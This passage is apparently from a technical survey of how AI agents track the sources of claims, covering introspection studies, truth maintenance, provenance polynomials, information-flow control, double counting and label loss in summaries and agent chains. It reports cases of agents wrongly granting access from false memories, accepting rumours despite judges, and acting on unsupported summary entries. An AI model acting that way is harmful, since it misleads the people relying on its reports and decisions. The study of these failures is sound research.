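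*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing an injection and naming it depend on largely different components. Gemma 3 27B could notice injections only after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training also seems to suppress the ability. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false reports also rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of an injection in the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, even when the model wrote that it had noticed nothing.

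Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these results show less than they seem to. They used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without directly altering the models' internal activity. The models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

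They also re-examined a study in which models learned from examples to predict how strongly their own activity favoured memory over the prompt. This ability would be very useful for tracing sources. But a simple classifier that saw only two words from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The models could therefore have relied on the words, without any access to their own activity.

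In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test. They injected the pattern for a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model to name the token or say there had been no injection. Three models named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. A small group of attention heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two others affected which token it named. The final test used only the 300 concepts that models had located best, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general.

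Zou and colleagues call it introspection when a model detects an unusual change in its own activity, provided its report depends on that change. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its activity as its own, separately from ordinary processing. For tracing sources, this dispute matters less than the fact that all the injection experiments used an artificial change. An agent that assumes a value of 55 does so through ordinary processing, so it may have nothing unusual to notice.

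### Assumptions and inferences over several steps

None of these studies reports an internal signal that separates an assumption from an inference, in one step or over several. The closest is *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025), which follows the influence of memory and context through several steps. It found that, in the hidden states, the pattern for chain-of-thought reasoning lies close to the direction for context. This is plausible because each sentence a model writes becomes part of its prompt. The finding also suggests that once an agent has written "station C is at 55", a probe for memory and context would classify the figure as context, whether the agent had read it, assumed it or derived it.

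Researchers could test for the missing signal by adapting AttriWiki's method. They could build pairs of runs, with the agent deriving a value of 55 in one and assuming it in the other, then train a probe on hidden states from several steps later. The wording of the two runs would have to match closely, since a phrase such as "I assume" would let a classifier distinguish them from the text alone. If the probe worked, researchers would still need to edit the signal, as Li and colleagues did, and check whether the agent became more or less cautious about the 55 in its report.

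Even a reliable signal would be lost during compaction, because the language model computes new hidden states from the summary that replaces the early part of a run. The probe would have to check the 55 before compaction, and the software would have to store the result with the number.

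## Carrying assumptions and shared sources through a chain of inference

Software that stores a source with every figure an agent reads still needs a rule for the figures the agent derives, such as the mean of 49 and the forecast of 51 in the nitrate run. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence, databases and computer security have each developed such rules.

### Truth maintenance

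In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for conclusions reached by another program, called the problem solver. The problem solver reports every inference it makes. The truth maintenance system stores each one as a justification, which links a conclusion to the claims it was inferred from, and works out which claims currently hold.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's system, in which every claim is either "in" (accepted) or "out" (not accepted). Each justification has two lists of claims, an inlist and an outlist, and is valid when every claim on the inlist is in and every claim on the outlist is out. A claim is in if it has a valid justification. The outlist lets the system accept a claim unless there is evidence against it.

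The claim "station C is at 55" could have last month's record on its inlist and "station C has changed since last month" on its outlist. Without evidence of a change, the 55 is in, and so are the mean of 49, the forecast of 51 and the conclusion that nitrate will exceed the limit. If a new reading of 43 arrives, the claim on the outlist comes in, the justification fails, and all four claims go out. A claim that is out lacks support but isn't necessarily false, so losing the reason to expect nitrate above the limit is not a reason to expect it below the limit.

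Doyle's system also rejects circular support, so two claims cannot stay believed only because each supports the other. This would break the loop that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which a second language model's reply confirms the claim it was asked to check, but only if the software records the reply as derived from that claim. If the software records the reply as an observation, the system cannot detect the circularity.

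De Kleer's main complaint was that Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. An analyst who wants to compare "station C is still at 55" with "leave station C out" has to switch from one to the other, and the system has no efficient way to switch back.

### Sets of assumptions

De Kleer's own system labels each claim with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He uses "assumption" more broadly than this account has so far, to mean anything the problem solver decides to accept without deriving it, which can include trusting a sensor reading.

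An environment is a set of assumptions. A claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. The claim's label is a list of environments that meets four conditions:

- **Consistent:** no environment on the list leads to a contradiction.
- **Sound:** the claim follows from every environment on the list.
- **Complete:** every consistent environment in which the claim holds contains one on the list.
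- **Minimal:** no environment on the list contains another.

For the nitrate run, A and B stand for trusting the readings at stations A and B, and F stands for trusting the forecasting model. C is the assumption that last month's value at station C still holds. D is the alternative assumption that station C's value is close to the mean of the other two and the agent can leave it out.

| Claim | Label | Without C, but with A, B, D and F |
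|---|---|---|
| Station C is at 55 | {C} | Falls |
| The mean is 49 | {A, B, C} | Falls |
| Nitrate will reach 51 | {A, B, C, F} | Falls |
| Nitrate will exceed the limit of 50 | {A, B, C, F} | Falls |
| Nitrate will reach 48 | {A, B, D, F} | Holds |

To withdraw C, the software checks whether any environment in a claim's label contains only remaining assumptions, without repeating the reasoning. The remaining assumptions are {A, B, D, F}, and the environment {A, B, C, F} includes C, so the conclusion that nitrate will exceed the limit is no longer supported.

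Assumptions C and D contradict each other, because station C is at 55 under one and at about 46 under the other. De Kleer calls such a combination a nogood. His system excludes every environment that contains both but keeps the conclusions that follow from either one alone. The agent can therefore report the forecasts of 48 and 51 side by side, each with its assumption.

This can take a lot of computation. With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so 30 assumptions give more than a billion. Most labels are far smaller because they contain only minimal environments, but in the worst case they grow exponentially. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), which uses de Kleer's method to control what agents may do, therefore limits each label to 64 environments.

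A label is also complete only relative to the inferences that the problem solver reported. If the agent never reported relying on C, the label for 51 would be {A, B, F}, and the forecast would wrongly still count as supported after someone withdrew C.

### Provenance polynomials

Database researchers had a similar problem with queries that combine rows from several tables into new rows. A simple provenance record lists the input rows that contributed to each result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed that such a list doesn't show whether a result needs every row on it. In the paper's example, two result rows have the same list, *r* and *s*. The query can derive either result from *r* and *s* together, but it can also derive the first from *r* alone and the second from *s* alone. If *s* turns out to be wrong, only the first result can still be derived.

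Their solution gives each input row a variable. Multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means there are alternative derivations. The first result has provenance 2*r*² + *rs*, because two derivations use *r* twice and a third uses *r* with *s*. The second result has 2*s*² + *rs*. Setting *s* to zero leaves 2*r*² for the first result and zero for the second.

We can use the same polynomial to answer different questions. If the database contains five copies of row *r* and one of row *s*, substituting these counts into 2*r*² + *rs* gives 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 copies of the first result. In a talk that year, Green and colleagues named two uses closer to the nitrate problem: deciding whether to trust a result and working out what to remove when someone deletes a source.

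Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *f* now stand for the same sources as A, B, C and F. Suppose that a laboratory has also tested its own samples and concluded, without using any of these sources, that nitrate will exceed the limit. Call this result *L*. The provenance is then:

- mean of 49: *a*·*b*·*c*
- nitrate will reach 51: *a*·*b*·*c*·*f*
- nitrate will exceed the limit: *a*·*b*·*c*·*f* + *L*

Withdrawing the assumption about station C means setting *c* to zero:

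*a*·*b*·0·*f* + *L* = 0 + *L* = *L*

The conclusion that nitrate will exceed the limit is still supported, though only by the laboratory, but the figure of 51 has to be dropped because the laboratory never gave it. The agent stated both claims in one sentence, so the software can keep one and drop the other only if it stores their provenance separately.

De Kleer's label for the conclusion would now contain {A, B, C, F} and {L}, which gives the same answer. The main difference is that a polynomial also counts the derivations and how often each uses a source. *AutoResearch* (2026) uses this close match to test the evidence ledger of a research agent. Its developers wrote separate versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's methods and compared their results with the ledger's after changes to the evidence.

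The 2007 paper covers queries that select, join and merge rows, but not averages. Treating an average as joint use of its inputs is reasonable, though it loses some information. Setting *c* to zero shows that 49 is no longer supported, but the calculation has to be redone to find that the mean without station C is 46.

### Why inherited labels spread to everything

Both methods require a record of which claims went into each inference. Information-flow control, a method from computer security, requires much less information. Software labels data at its source, for example as "confidential" or "untrusted", and every output inherits the labels of its inputs. Wang and colleagues count one of the method's founding works, Denning's 1976 lattice model, among the foundations of research on agent provenance.

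To track sources, the label could be a set of source names, and combining labels would mean taking their union. This is easy in a small program with clear inputs. A language model, however, reads its whole context window each time it generates a token, and any part of the window may influence any part of the output, so the safe rule is to give every output all the labels in the window.

By the end of the nitrate run, the window contains the readings from A and B, last month's value for C and the forecast. If the agent now writes "station A is at 44", the software labels this sentence with all four sources. If someone then withdraws the assumption about station C, the software would also flag the reading from station A, although it doesn't depend on C. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", which defeats the purpose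 of labels.

Even the union of labels covers only what was in the context window, so a claim from the language model's weights would carry the window's labels but no label for its actual source.

The labels also can't represent alternatives. The conclusion that nitrate will exceed the limit would have the label {A, B, C, F, L}, which doesn't show that L alone is enough to support it. Green and colleagues found the same weakness in plain lists of sources. It matters less in security, where missing one leak is often worse than blocking several harmless actions.

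Labels spread further when each one covers more data. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents with information-flow control, keeps one label for a whole file. If an agent downloads a script from an untrusted address and runs it, every file the script writes becomes untrusted.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far better system design could slow this "label creep". Without using a language model, they generated tasks of 20 tool calls and divided each among a team of agents. Some calls introduced a "high" label, and any agent that received the label kept it. With five agents and four such calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls with the high label by about five percentage points, compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate.

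Using more agents and limiting the sensitive tools to a few of them also reduced the spread of labels. But labels still spread with direct links, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove them.

In provenance tracking, removing a source from an output's label means establishing that the source did not influence the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes one way to do this. The software identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the language model write the response again with only those messages in its prompt. The other messages can then affect the new response only through the choice of which messages to keep. This takes at least one extra model call, and the shorter label still doesn't show whether the remaining sources support the claim.

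### Counting one report three times

Judging how strong the evidence for a claim is also requires knowing the claim's sources. Suppose the odds that nitrate will exceed the limit are 1:1, and a report arrives that is four times as likely if nitrate will exceed the limit as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 4:1, a probability of 80%.

Now suppose that three agents read this report and each tells a lead agent that nitrate will exceed the limit. If the lead agent treats their messages as independent, it calculates

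1:1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1

This is a probability of 98.5%. The correct odds are still 4:1, or 80%, because the other two messages add no evidence once the first agent has relayed the report. They would have arrived with the same content whether or not the report was right.

If *r* stands for the report, the provenance of the conclusion is *r* + *r* + *r*, or 3*r*, and de Kleer's label would contain {R} just once. Both records show that the conclusion depends on one report, but neither gives a probability. Software that read the 3 as three independent confirmations would make the same mistake as the lead agent.

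Engineers who combine sensor readings have long known this problem. Two radars tracking the same aircraft can make the same error when it turns unexpectedly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard correction. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, they are worth

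*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. Three sources are worth 3 if *ρ* is 0, 1.5 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. Three matching reports with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore raise the odds in the example to 4^1.5, or 8:1. When engineers don't know the correlation, they can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which gives up some information to avoid overstating certainty.

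To avoid double counting, agent systems often tell the language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on problems that have an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source ranged from independent to identical. Across that range, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3, 1.7, 1.3 and 1 independent reports, respectively.

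When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and the average squared error in their probabilities rose by 0.044. The rule would add about the same error to probabilities that had been exactly right before. This increase corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

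Counting each source once is the right rule for agents that only relay a report. If three agents instead take their own readings with the same badly calibrated sensor, the readings share one source of error but still contain some separate information. The software would therefore need to record how the agents obtained their figures as well as where the figures came from.

Adding a reviewer may not stop agents from accepting unsupported claims. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and often accepted a rumour that the evidence didn't establish. More than half still accepted it when the system used majority voting or a judge, even though the judge could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

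### Whether a language model can supply the inference steps

Truth maintenance and provenance polynomials need explicit inference steps, which De Kleer's problem solver provides by reporting every inference. A language model does not expose these steps, and its written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

Language models are also unreliable at doing this themselves. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to choose among three candidates by taking the one with priority, or the highest scorer if none had priority. After a model chose the candidate with priority, the researchers withdrew that priority and asked again.

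The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate now had the highest score, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate still had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. They tended to discard the conclusion along with one of its supports. In the nitrate example, they would abandon the conclusion about the limit when *c* goes to zero, even though *L* remains.

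Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to reconsider the remaining evidence helped much less. Two sets of logic problems showed the same pattern. But on bAbI, a set of short stories with changing facts, models that answered directly did worse when the answer should have changed. Larger models may do better, but a program that stores the justifications can recompute the answer exactly.

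Several recent systems therefore have the language model write down its justifications and leave ordinary software to withdraw whatever loses its support. In *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026), Claude Sonnet built a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, from 300 abstracts of cancer research. For each item it added, the model listed alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly enough to support the item. When someone retracts a source, the software keeps an item if at least one of its sets is intact, as in de Kleer's system.

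Choudhary then checked these lists by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Choudhary tested two kinds of withdrawal: 61 abstracts of papers that had actually been retracted, and all statements of a type judged unsound.

| What the list supported | Agreement after retractions | Agreement after removing a type of statement |
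|---|---|---|
| A decision that two names mean the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary, with one list for all its sentences | 33% | 36% |
| A single sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

The lists for whole summaries failed because evidence for one sentence could be enough to retain the entire summary. Storing one provenance record for "nitrate will reach 51 mg/L, which is over the limit" creates the same problem. The samples were small, with 7 and 25 affected summaries. The check also can't establish whether the sources support an item, because the model may produce the same conclusion from its weights.

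The model has to write an item's justifications when it creates the item, because comparing a rebuilt graph with the old one would not reveal what retracted abstracts had affected. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted abstracts changed only 6,248.

Dependencies can also be several steps long. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated agents that remember which pieces of software have passed a check. In one case, a library passed because a component it used had passed, and the component depended on a signing key. Many sessions later, the user mentioned that someone had revoked the key. An agent that stored facts separately still remembered that the library had passed, and published it.

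Across such cases, this kind of agent published 62% of the items with a failed dependency. The team's system, Tether, stores what each result depends on and marks the result "unsettled" if any dependency fails. It reduced the rate to 0.3% and used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. But when users described the dependencies in a different session from the check, the rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Tether is accurate mainly when the dependencies are in the language model's context as it records the result.

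In terms of provenance polynomials, Tether uses multiplication (inputs that are all required) but not addition (alternative derivations). This suits software in which every component has to pass, but Tether would discard the nitrate conclusion without taking the laboratory's result into account.

Other systems avoid asking a language model for the links. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system of the same name as truth maintenance for memories in ordinary language. In their tests, the links between memories came with the data. PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. It made 11 without the step that passes changes along the links, but the difference between 3 and 11 could be due to chance. Each case had only six earlier memories, so the language model could usually see the new evidence anyway. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic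 Quorums* relies on inference rules that people write in advance, and its guarantees hold only if those rules describe the system correctly.

The objection is therefore strongest for steps inside the language model. Much of an agent's work happens in tools, where software can record the inputs and outputs directly. In the nitrate run, software can record the database queries, the forecast and, if the agent uses a tool to calculate it, the mean. The decision to use last month's value is not a tool call, so the software would receive the value 55 with no sign that it was an assumption.

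Developers could narrow this gap by having the averaging tool accept references to stored records instead of typed numbers. The agent would then have to pass a reference to last month's record, and the software could compare its date with those of the other readings and add assumption C automatically. If the agent needed to type a number, the software could treat it as an assumption until someone supplied a source.

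## How source labels are lost when claims are passed on

Suppose the software correctly marks the 55 for station C as an assumption. The mark helps the water authority only if it stays with the number whenever an agent summarises the run, writes a note or passes its findings to another agent.

### A true claim can lose its label

Label loss happens when a claim is passed on without the information about where it came from or how certain it was. For example, the agent's notes might read "Station C is offline, so we assume it is still at 55 mg/L," and a later summary could shorten this to "Station C is at 55 mg/L." Even if the nitrate level there is 55 mg/L, a reader of the summary can't tell that it was assumed rather than measured.

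Label loss is different from error. If the summary read "we assume station C is still at 53", the number would be wrong, but the reader would know to check it. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls label loss "factwashing" and notes that tests of factual accuracy would score a rewrite that drops the label as correct. A label can be lost through semantic laundering by a tool or in an ordinary summary.

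Software that looks for particular words misses many hedges and attributions. On sentences annotated by other researchers, Kwon's word lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because there are too many ways to express doubt or name a source. The share of bad entries due to label loss also varies with the type of material. In a labelled set of agent memories, it was 55% for entries drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% for those drawn from business email.

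### How a hypothesis about a muscle disease became a fact

Scientists also lose source labels when they cite each other. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations between them. A second investigator checked the data taken from 17% of the papers.

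The clearest case of a lost label concerned whether β amyloid appears before other abnormalities, which would make it a more plausible cause of the disease. An early paper suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes", but a later one cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before the damage. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. The hypothesis came to be stated as fact through citation alone, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation. Nine of the 37 citations were to papers that contained no statement about timing.

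Citations also gave a one-sided picture of the evidence. Four papers, all from one laboratory, had data supporting the main belief, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. The four received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. In one of the other six, researchers found none of the related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Those citations misreported the result, so they are errors rather than cases of label loss.

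Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to the next. Of the 220,553 supportive paths, 63% ran through a single review with no data of its own. Treating the papers on these paths as independent evidence would be double counting. But the number of paths exaggerates the support, because paths multiply as a network grows. Between 1996 and 2007, they increased 777-fold, while supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636.

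Of nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health, eight contained biased citations or facts invented through citation. One justified its project by stating as fact that β amyloid appears early, although the papers it cited had described this only as a hypothesis or as likely.

Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and evidence from one disease can't show how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the surgery works was cited only twice in that network.

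### Wrong functions in protein databases

Databases can spread claims faster than papers can because software does the copying. Laboratories have tested the functions of only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For the rest, software usually finds a similar protein and copies the function listed for it.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases listed the wrong function for a protein. They took 7,255 entries from four databases, each assigned to one of 37 well-studied enzyme families. They checked whether each protein matched the broad group (superfamily) and the specific family, whether it had the parts needed for the reaction, and whether it scored high enough against a statistical model of the family. They counted an entry as misannotated if it failed any check.

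In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. In Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, the rate was close to 0% for most families. The share of new entries with errors in GenBank NR, one of the automated databases, rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005.

Most errors in GenBank NR (85%) gave a protein a more specific function than the evidence supported. Lost labels probably contributed to this. For example, the Pfam database uses the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a structure that many different enzymes share. Other databases copied the name but left out the word "domain" and the reference to Pfam. The entry then appears to describe one enzyme that carries out both reactions, but this superfamily contains no such enzyme.

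Schnoes and colleagues also found clusters of similar proteins labeled with the same wrong function, which suggests that software had copied early mistakes. They could not confirm this, because the records didn't show where each annotation came from. Without that information, a correction to one entry can't be passed on to its copies. When the team rechecked 111 misannotated entries, only three had been corrected.

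Schnoes and colleagues ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" because databases don't use them consistently, so some entries they counted as wrong had been marked as tentative. Their comparison with Swiss-Prot also overstates the benefit of hand curation, since Swiss-Prot is weighted towards well-studied proteins. They recommend attaching evidence codes, like those in the Gene Ontology, to every annotation.

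### Unsupported claims in a chain of agents

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether attaching such information helps when language models pass claims to each other. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that its annotators could neither support nor refute from Wikipedia. Each claim went through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence.

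Across four conditions, the chain used either the same language model five times or five different ones, and the agents passed on either plain text or a structured record. The record contained the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier steps. All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The provenance preservation rate is the share of outputs at a given stage that pass all five of these checks:

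1. The output is valid JSON, a standard data format, and contains a claim.
2. The support status matches the one the agent received.
3. The source matches.
4. The evidence matches.
5. The history and the count of steps are right for that stage.

The table shows the results for the chain of five different models. A claim counts as unchanged if, according to an automatic classifier, it still meant the same as the original.

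| Stage | Claim unchanged, plain text | Claim unchanged, with record | Record preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3 8B | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma 3 4B | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4. Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% |
| 5. Granite 3.3 8B | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

When one model filled all five positions, 62.7% of claims were unchanged at the end of the chain with plain text and 97.0% with the record. The preservation rate in those chains ranged from 84.3% to 93.6% across stages.

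Each output is compared only with what that agent received, so Granite would pass by accurately copying a record that Mistral had damaged. Granite's 99.9% therefore does not mean that nearly all records reached the end intact. Cao and Dou tested only one order, so Mistral's low rate may be partly due to its place in the chain.

The record reduced the share of unsupported details in the mixed chain's final output from 59% to 3%. The reason is less clear, because the agents with a record also had to fill in a form with a field for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy the claim word for word. A third condition, with the form but no information about sources, would have separated the effect of the form from the effect of the source information.

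Repeating an unsupported claim exactly also counts as a success in this study. An agent that wrote "there is no evidence either way" would have used the label well, but the classifier would probably have marked its answer as a change in meaning. No agent had to make a decision that depended on the label.

### Copying a label and using it

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, did give agents such a decision. The agent handled requests for access to a system, and its memory wrongly described Alice, a user with view-only access, as an administrator. The table shows how often the agent wrongly granted a request under each way of presenting the memory.

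| Language model | Stated as fact | Tagged as unverified | With an instruction not to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag was in the prompt every time, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen granted just as many requests with it as without it, so preserving every tag would not have protected this system. The instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but all five models still referred every request to someone else when Alice's recorded status was accurate.

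Expressing doubt in the sentence itself worked better than adding a tag. When the memory described Alice's status as "recorded but never verified", wrong grants fell to 1% or less for every model. With "probably", the rate was as high as 40%, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement of fact. How confident the sentence sounded mattered most. Adding that the information came from a user made little difference, except with Haiku.

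Three of the models made the right decision every time when they could also look Alice up in a staff directory. However, the directory was always correct, and a real second source may not be. All five models are well behind current ones, so newer models may respond more to tags. Each test also used only a few constructed scenarios.

### What a compressed run leaves out

An agent can lose source labels each time it compacts the history of a long run. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna with the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. They checked whether each entry contained information from a tool's output or the previous summary.

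Only 3.4% of entries listing exact identifiers had no qualifying source, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of remaining tasks and 86.1% of outstanding user requests. The last figure is less serious than it looks because the user's original instructions did not count as a source, so an accurate restatement of them could be counted as unsupported.

These entries caused failures. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that went wrong, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry from a summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three entries contradicted a tool output. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for, but the summary recorded the task as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found.

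Their remedy is to delete entries without a source after each compaction. This increased the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the benchmark and model. But deletion could also cause label loss. Suppose one entry in the nitrate summary is "station C: 55" and another is "treat last month's value as current". The number has a source in the database but the assumption doesn't, so the filter might keep the 55 and delete the assumption.

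Keeping a conclusion without its basis can be worse than losing both. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), one language model summarised a conversation of about 25 turns, and another used the summary to work out an amount of money. The right amount depended on a rule mentioned in passing. Ordinary summaries often kept an outdated answer and dropped the rule, and the second model then repeated the wrong answer in up to 39% of trials. With no summary, it always declined to answer. Asking the first model to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer made errors much easier to correct, even when the summaries were shorter.

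A system can also introduce errors when it combines memory entries. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a combined entry can be unsupported even if each fact in it is supported, for example when it presents a plan as something that has already happened. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which compacts successful runs partway through and lets the agent continue, found that compaction can distort the state of a task as well as omit information.

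The way a label is written affects whether it survives. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways. One put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A language model then compressed each claim together with unrelated notes. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had to fit eight notes into 25 words:

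| What happened to the claim | In brackets | On labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its label | 21% | 44% |
| Kept as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Dropped | 52% | 45% |

Labelled lines raised the share of claims kept with their label by about 15 percentage points for both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across the two tightest word limits. A repeat with 60 new claims, whose result Kwon had publicly predicted in advance, gave almost the same result for Haiku. With looser limits, the difference was small. Labelled lines also did badly when two sources disagreed, because there was only one line for the source.

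In the access test, doubt worked best when it was written into the sentence, but here a label kept in a separate field survived compression better. Software could store the label as a field and write it back into the sentence whenever an agent is about to use the claim, though Kwon did not test this combination.

### Separate stores for facts and opinions

Many agents also keep a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, both stored a remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Her access ended later, in a session that the memory did not cover. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session as the remark, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none.

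Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe a memory system, Hindsight, that keeps different kinds of claim apart. It has four stores:

- **World:** facts about the outside world.
- **Experience:** what the agent itself has done or recommended.
- **Opinion:** the agent's judgments, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1.
- **Observation:** summaries of a person or thing, compiled from several facts.

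Calling a summary compiled from other facts an "observation" is confusing, because it is an inference in the sense used here. There is also no separate place for testimony or assumptions. "Alice works at Google" goes into the world store even if the only evidence is that someone said so in a conversation, and facts in that store have no confidence score.

On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations, a 20-billion-parameter model answered 39.0% correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt and 83.6% with Hindsight. With Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers, Hindsight scored 91.4%. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) cites a later result on BEAM, a test with 10 million tokens of conversation, where Hindsight scored 64.1% and the next-best system 40.6%.

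These scores measure whether the answers were right. A language model decides which store each claim belongs in, and Latimer and colleagues do not report how often it chooses correctly. Hindsight also searches its memory in four ways, which could explain much of the improvement even if separating the stores contributed nothing.

The rule for updating opinions raises confidence in an opinion by a fixed amount for each new fact that agrees with it, even if the facts share a source. If the amount were 0.1, three copies of one report would raise confidence from 0.6 to 0.9.

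Another approach is to keep the original conversations and go back to them when necessary. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a language model answers from summaries if they contain the explicit answer and searches more deeply if they are ambiguous. This check could fail if a summary has lost its source labels. "Station C is at 55" looks like an explicit answer, so the model would have no reason to search, whereas "we assume station C is still at 55" might have prompted it to.

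### How small losses add up

If a source label survives each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it survives *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 97% chance per step, the label has a 54% chance of surviving 20 steps. With a 99% chance per step, it has an 82% chance. A 95% chance of surviving all 20 steps requires a 99.7% chance per step.

Cao and Dou report a rate for each stage but not for whole chains, which the same calculation can estimate. Multiplying the five rates for the same-model chains suggests that about 60% kept the record intact at every stage. But the stages may not be independent. The true figure could be as high as 84% if the same chains kept failing, or as low as 52% if no chain failed twice. In the mixed chain, nearly all the failures happened at the Mistral stage, so the figure must be between 64.2% and 64.6% whether or not the stages are independent.

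Losses at different steps may not be independent, partly because some labels are easier to lose than others. Suppose half the labels in a report are never lost and the other half survive each step with probability 0.94. The average survival rate for the first step is 0.97, but it rises in later steps because the fragile labels disappear early. After 20 steps, about 65% of the labels remain, compared with 54% if every label had a 0.97 chance of surviving each step. The wording of claims followed a similar pattern in Cao and Dou's same-model chains with plain text. The first agent changed 25% of the claims, yet 63% were still intact after five stages, compared with the 23% expected if every agent had changed the same share.

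Steps also differ in how many labels they lose. Passing a message along may lose almost none, while one compaction can remove every label in the run. An average of 0.54 could therefore describe a system in which about half the reports keep all their labels and the rest keep none. For the water authority, that is a very different risk from losing about half the labels in every report.

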